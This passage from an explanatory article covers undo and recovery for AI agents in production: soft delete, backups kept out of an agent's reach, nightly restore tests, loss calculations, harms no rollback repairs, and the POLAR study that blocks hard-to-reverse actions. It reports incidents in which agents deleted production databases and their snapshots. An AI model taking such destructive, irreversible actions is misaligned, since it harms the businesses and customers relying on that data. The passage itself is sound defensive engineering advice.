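Production teams can get much of the benefit of undo without a special runtime. Soft delete, which marks data as deleted but keeps it recoverable for a set time, is the easiest measure for a cloud provider to add. Railway already delayed deletions made on its website by 48 hours, and after the PocketOS incident it applied the same delay to deletions requested by programs. Abdelwahab says Railway now delays the deletion of backups too, so they no longer appear to vanish with the volume. The aim is to put the point of no return "as far away from a single click as possible".

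Soft deletion would have turned the PocketOS deletion into a brief interruption if someone had noticed it and known how to reverse it within two days. If the deletion happens on a Friday afternoon, the deadline is Sunday afternoon. Soft deletion also doesn't protect against commands that run inside the database. If an agent empties a table or overwrites every price, the volume still exists, so the provider has no deleted volume to restore.

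Recovering from those mistakes requires a backup that the agent's credentials cannot delete. In Kaya and colleagues' database experiment, each vendor's recommended backup prevented every permanent loss, but the agents in that part of the test had no way to attack the backup. At DataTalks.Club, one command deleted both the database and the snapshots its owner could see.

Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, says he now makes backups outside Terraform and stores copies in S3, Amazon's file storage service, with versioning enabled, so S3 keeps the earlier version of a deleted file. He also enabled deletion protection for the database in both Terraform and AWS, though he notes that someone could still remove that protection from the command line. An agent with his full AWS login could do the same, so it would be safer to keep backups in a separate account, where the production system can add copies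 but not delete them.

### Testing the restore every night

A backup that nobody has restored may turn out to be incomplete or unusable. Grigorev now tests his automatically:

1. AWS backs up the database at 2 a.m.
2. At about 3 a.m., a script creates a new database from that backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes.
3. A second script runs a simple query, such as counting the e-mail addresses, to check that the new database works.
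4. The system stops the new database, so that he pays only for storage, and deletes the one from the previous night.

He therefore always has a recent copy he can start if production fails. The test is much better than assuming backups work, but a successful count doesn't prove that all the data is there. Comparing the count with production, or checking a few recent records, would be a better test. The scripts also delete a database every night, so their permissions should cover only the test copies.

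### How much a recovery loses

Even a successful recovery takes time and usually loses some data. Suppose a booking service takes 40 bookings an hour, day and night, and an agent deletes its database at 11 p.m. As at DataTalks.Club, the last backup is from 2 a.m. that day and recovery takes 24 hours. The backup is 21 hours old, so it is missing 840 bookings, and the service can't take another 960 while it is down.

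A tested copy that is ready to start in half an hour would reduce the 960 bookings missed during the restore to 20. It would not recover the 840 bookings made after the 2 a.m. backup, because it contains the same data as that backup. Hourly backups would limit this loss to at most 40 bookings. Teams should therefore measure both the age of the newest usable backup and the time a restore takes, since improving one may not improve the other.

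This example assumes someone notices the deletion immediately. If the shop keeps backups for a week and discovers its currency error after ten days, every backup contains the error. The shop then has to work out the right currency for each order and correct the rows one by one, which is a compensating action rather than a rollback.

### Damage that rollback can't repair

A rollback works only on systems the team controls. If an agent publishes customers' addresses, the team can take down the page but can't make people forget what they read or delete the copies they saved. Cancelling a leaked password prevents further use but doesn't reverse what someone has already done with it. The team can follow a mistaken e-mail with a correction. A settled payment is usually final unless the recipient agrees to return it.

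Changes to a database's structure are harder to reverse once customers have used the new version. Suppose a later release of the shop's software replaces the "price" column with "amount" and "currency", then deletes "price". Three hours later the team finds a serious bug and wants to return to the old version, but the old code needs the "price" column. Restoring the database from before the release would bring the column back but lose three hours of orders. Copying the amounts into a new "price" column would keep the orders, but the old code would treat 80 euros as 80 dollars.

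Zhuang and colleagues point out that such operations are routine in engineering and that the tools performing them can't undo them. A team can avoid most of the trouble by postponing the deletion. The shop could keep the old column for a few weeks, write every new order to both columns, and delete the old one only when it no longer expects to revert the change. Orders in euros would still need special handling during that time, because no dollar price describes them exactly.

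The saga for the currency field has a similar limit. Removing the new column was safe because no customers had reached the new servers. After an hour of orders from Germany, removing it would have destroyed the only record of the currencies used in those orders.

### Whether easy undo encourages risk

A reliable undo might lead people to give agents more dangerous work, or lead agents to take more chances. Some designs partly intend this. Chen and colleagues see it as an advantage that STRATUS can attempt "ambitious, complex repairs". *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a tool whose instructions tell the agent that going back is "usually cheaper than patching a bad trajectory". That may be good advice in a sandbox, but an agent that followed it in production could abandon a half-finished change that needed careful repair.

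None of these studies measured whether being able to undo actions leads people or agents to take more risks. The clearest evidence comes from Grigorev, who writes that he "over-relied on backups" that he only assumed existed. This is a single case, and it involved a false belief about undo rather than a working way to undo. But it suggests that people consider recovery when deciding how closely to watch an agent.

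A team with tested backups can reasonably take some extra risk. Suppose the backups reduce the unrecoverable share of a deleted database from 20% to 1%. The team could then give its agents 20 times as many jobs that risk such a deletion before its expected permanent loss from deletions returned to the old level. But backups can't undo leaks, so if each job carries the same chance of exposing customers' data, the expected loss from leaks would be 20 times as high. A team that relaxes its supervision because it has good backups should do so only for actions the backups can reverse.

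A harness could enforce that distinction by checking whether an action can be undone before allowing it. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a strict version of this check on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Their system looks up each proposed action in a hand-written table, tries to construct a sequence of steps that would reverse it, and scores that sequence from 0 to 1 by its weakest step. It blocks any action whose score is below 0.8.

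The average task score rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 points, but stronger models often did worse. The best model's score fell from 0.66 to 0.54 for the airline and from 0.38 to 0.17 for the shop. These scores measure whether the agent completed its task, not how much harm the system prevented, so some of the decline may be an acceptable tradeoff for preventing harm. But customers often want an agent to do something irreversible, and one that never can is of limited use to them.

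Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the user to confirm an action instead of blocking it, but they have verified comparative results only for the version that blocks actions. Asking is probably better for deployment work, since many ordinary releases include a step that cannot be exactly reversed.
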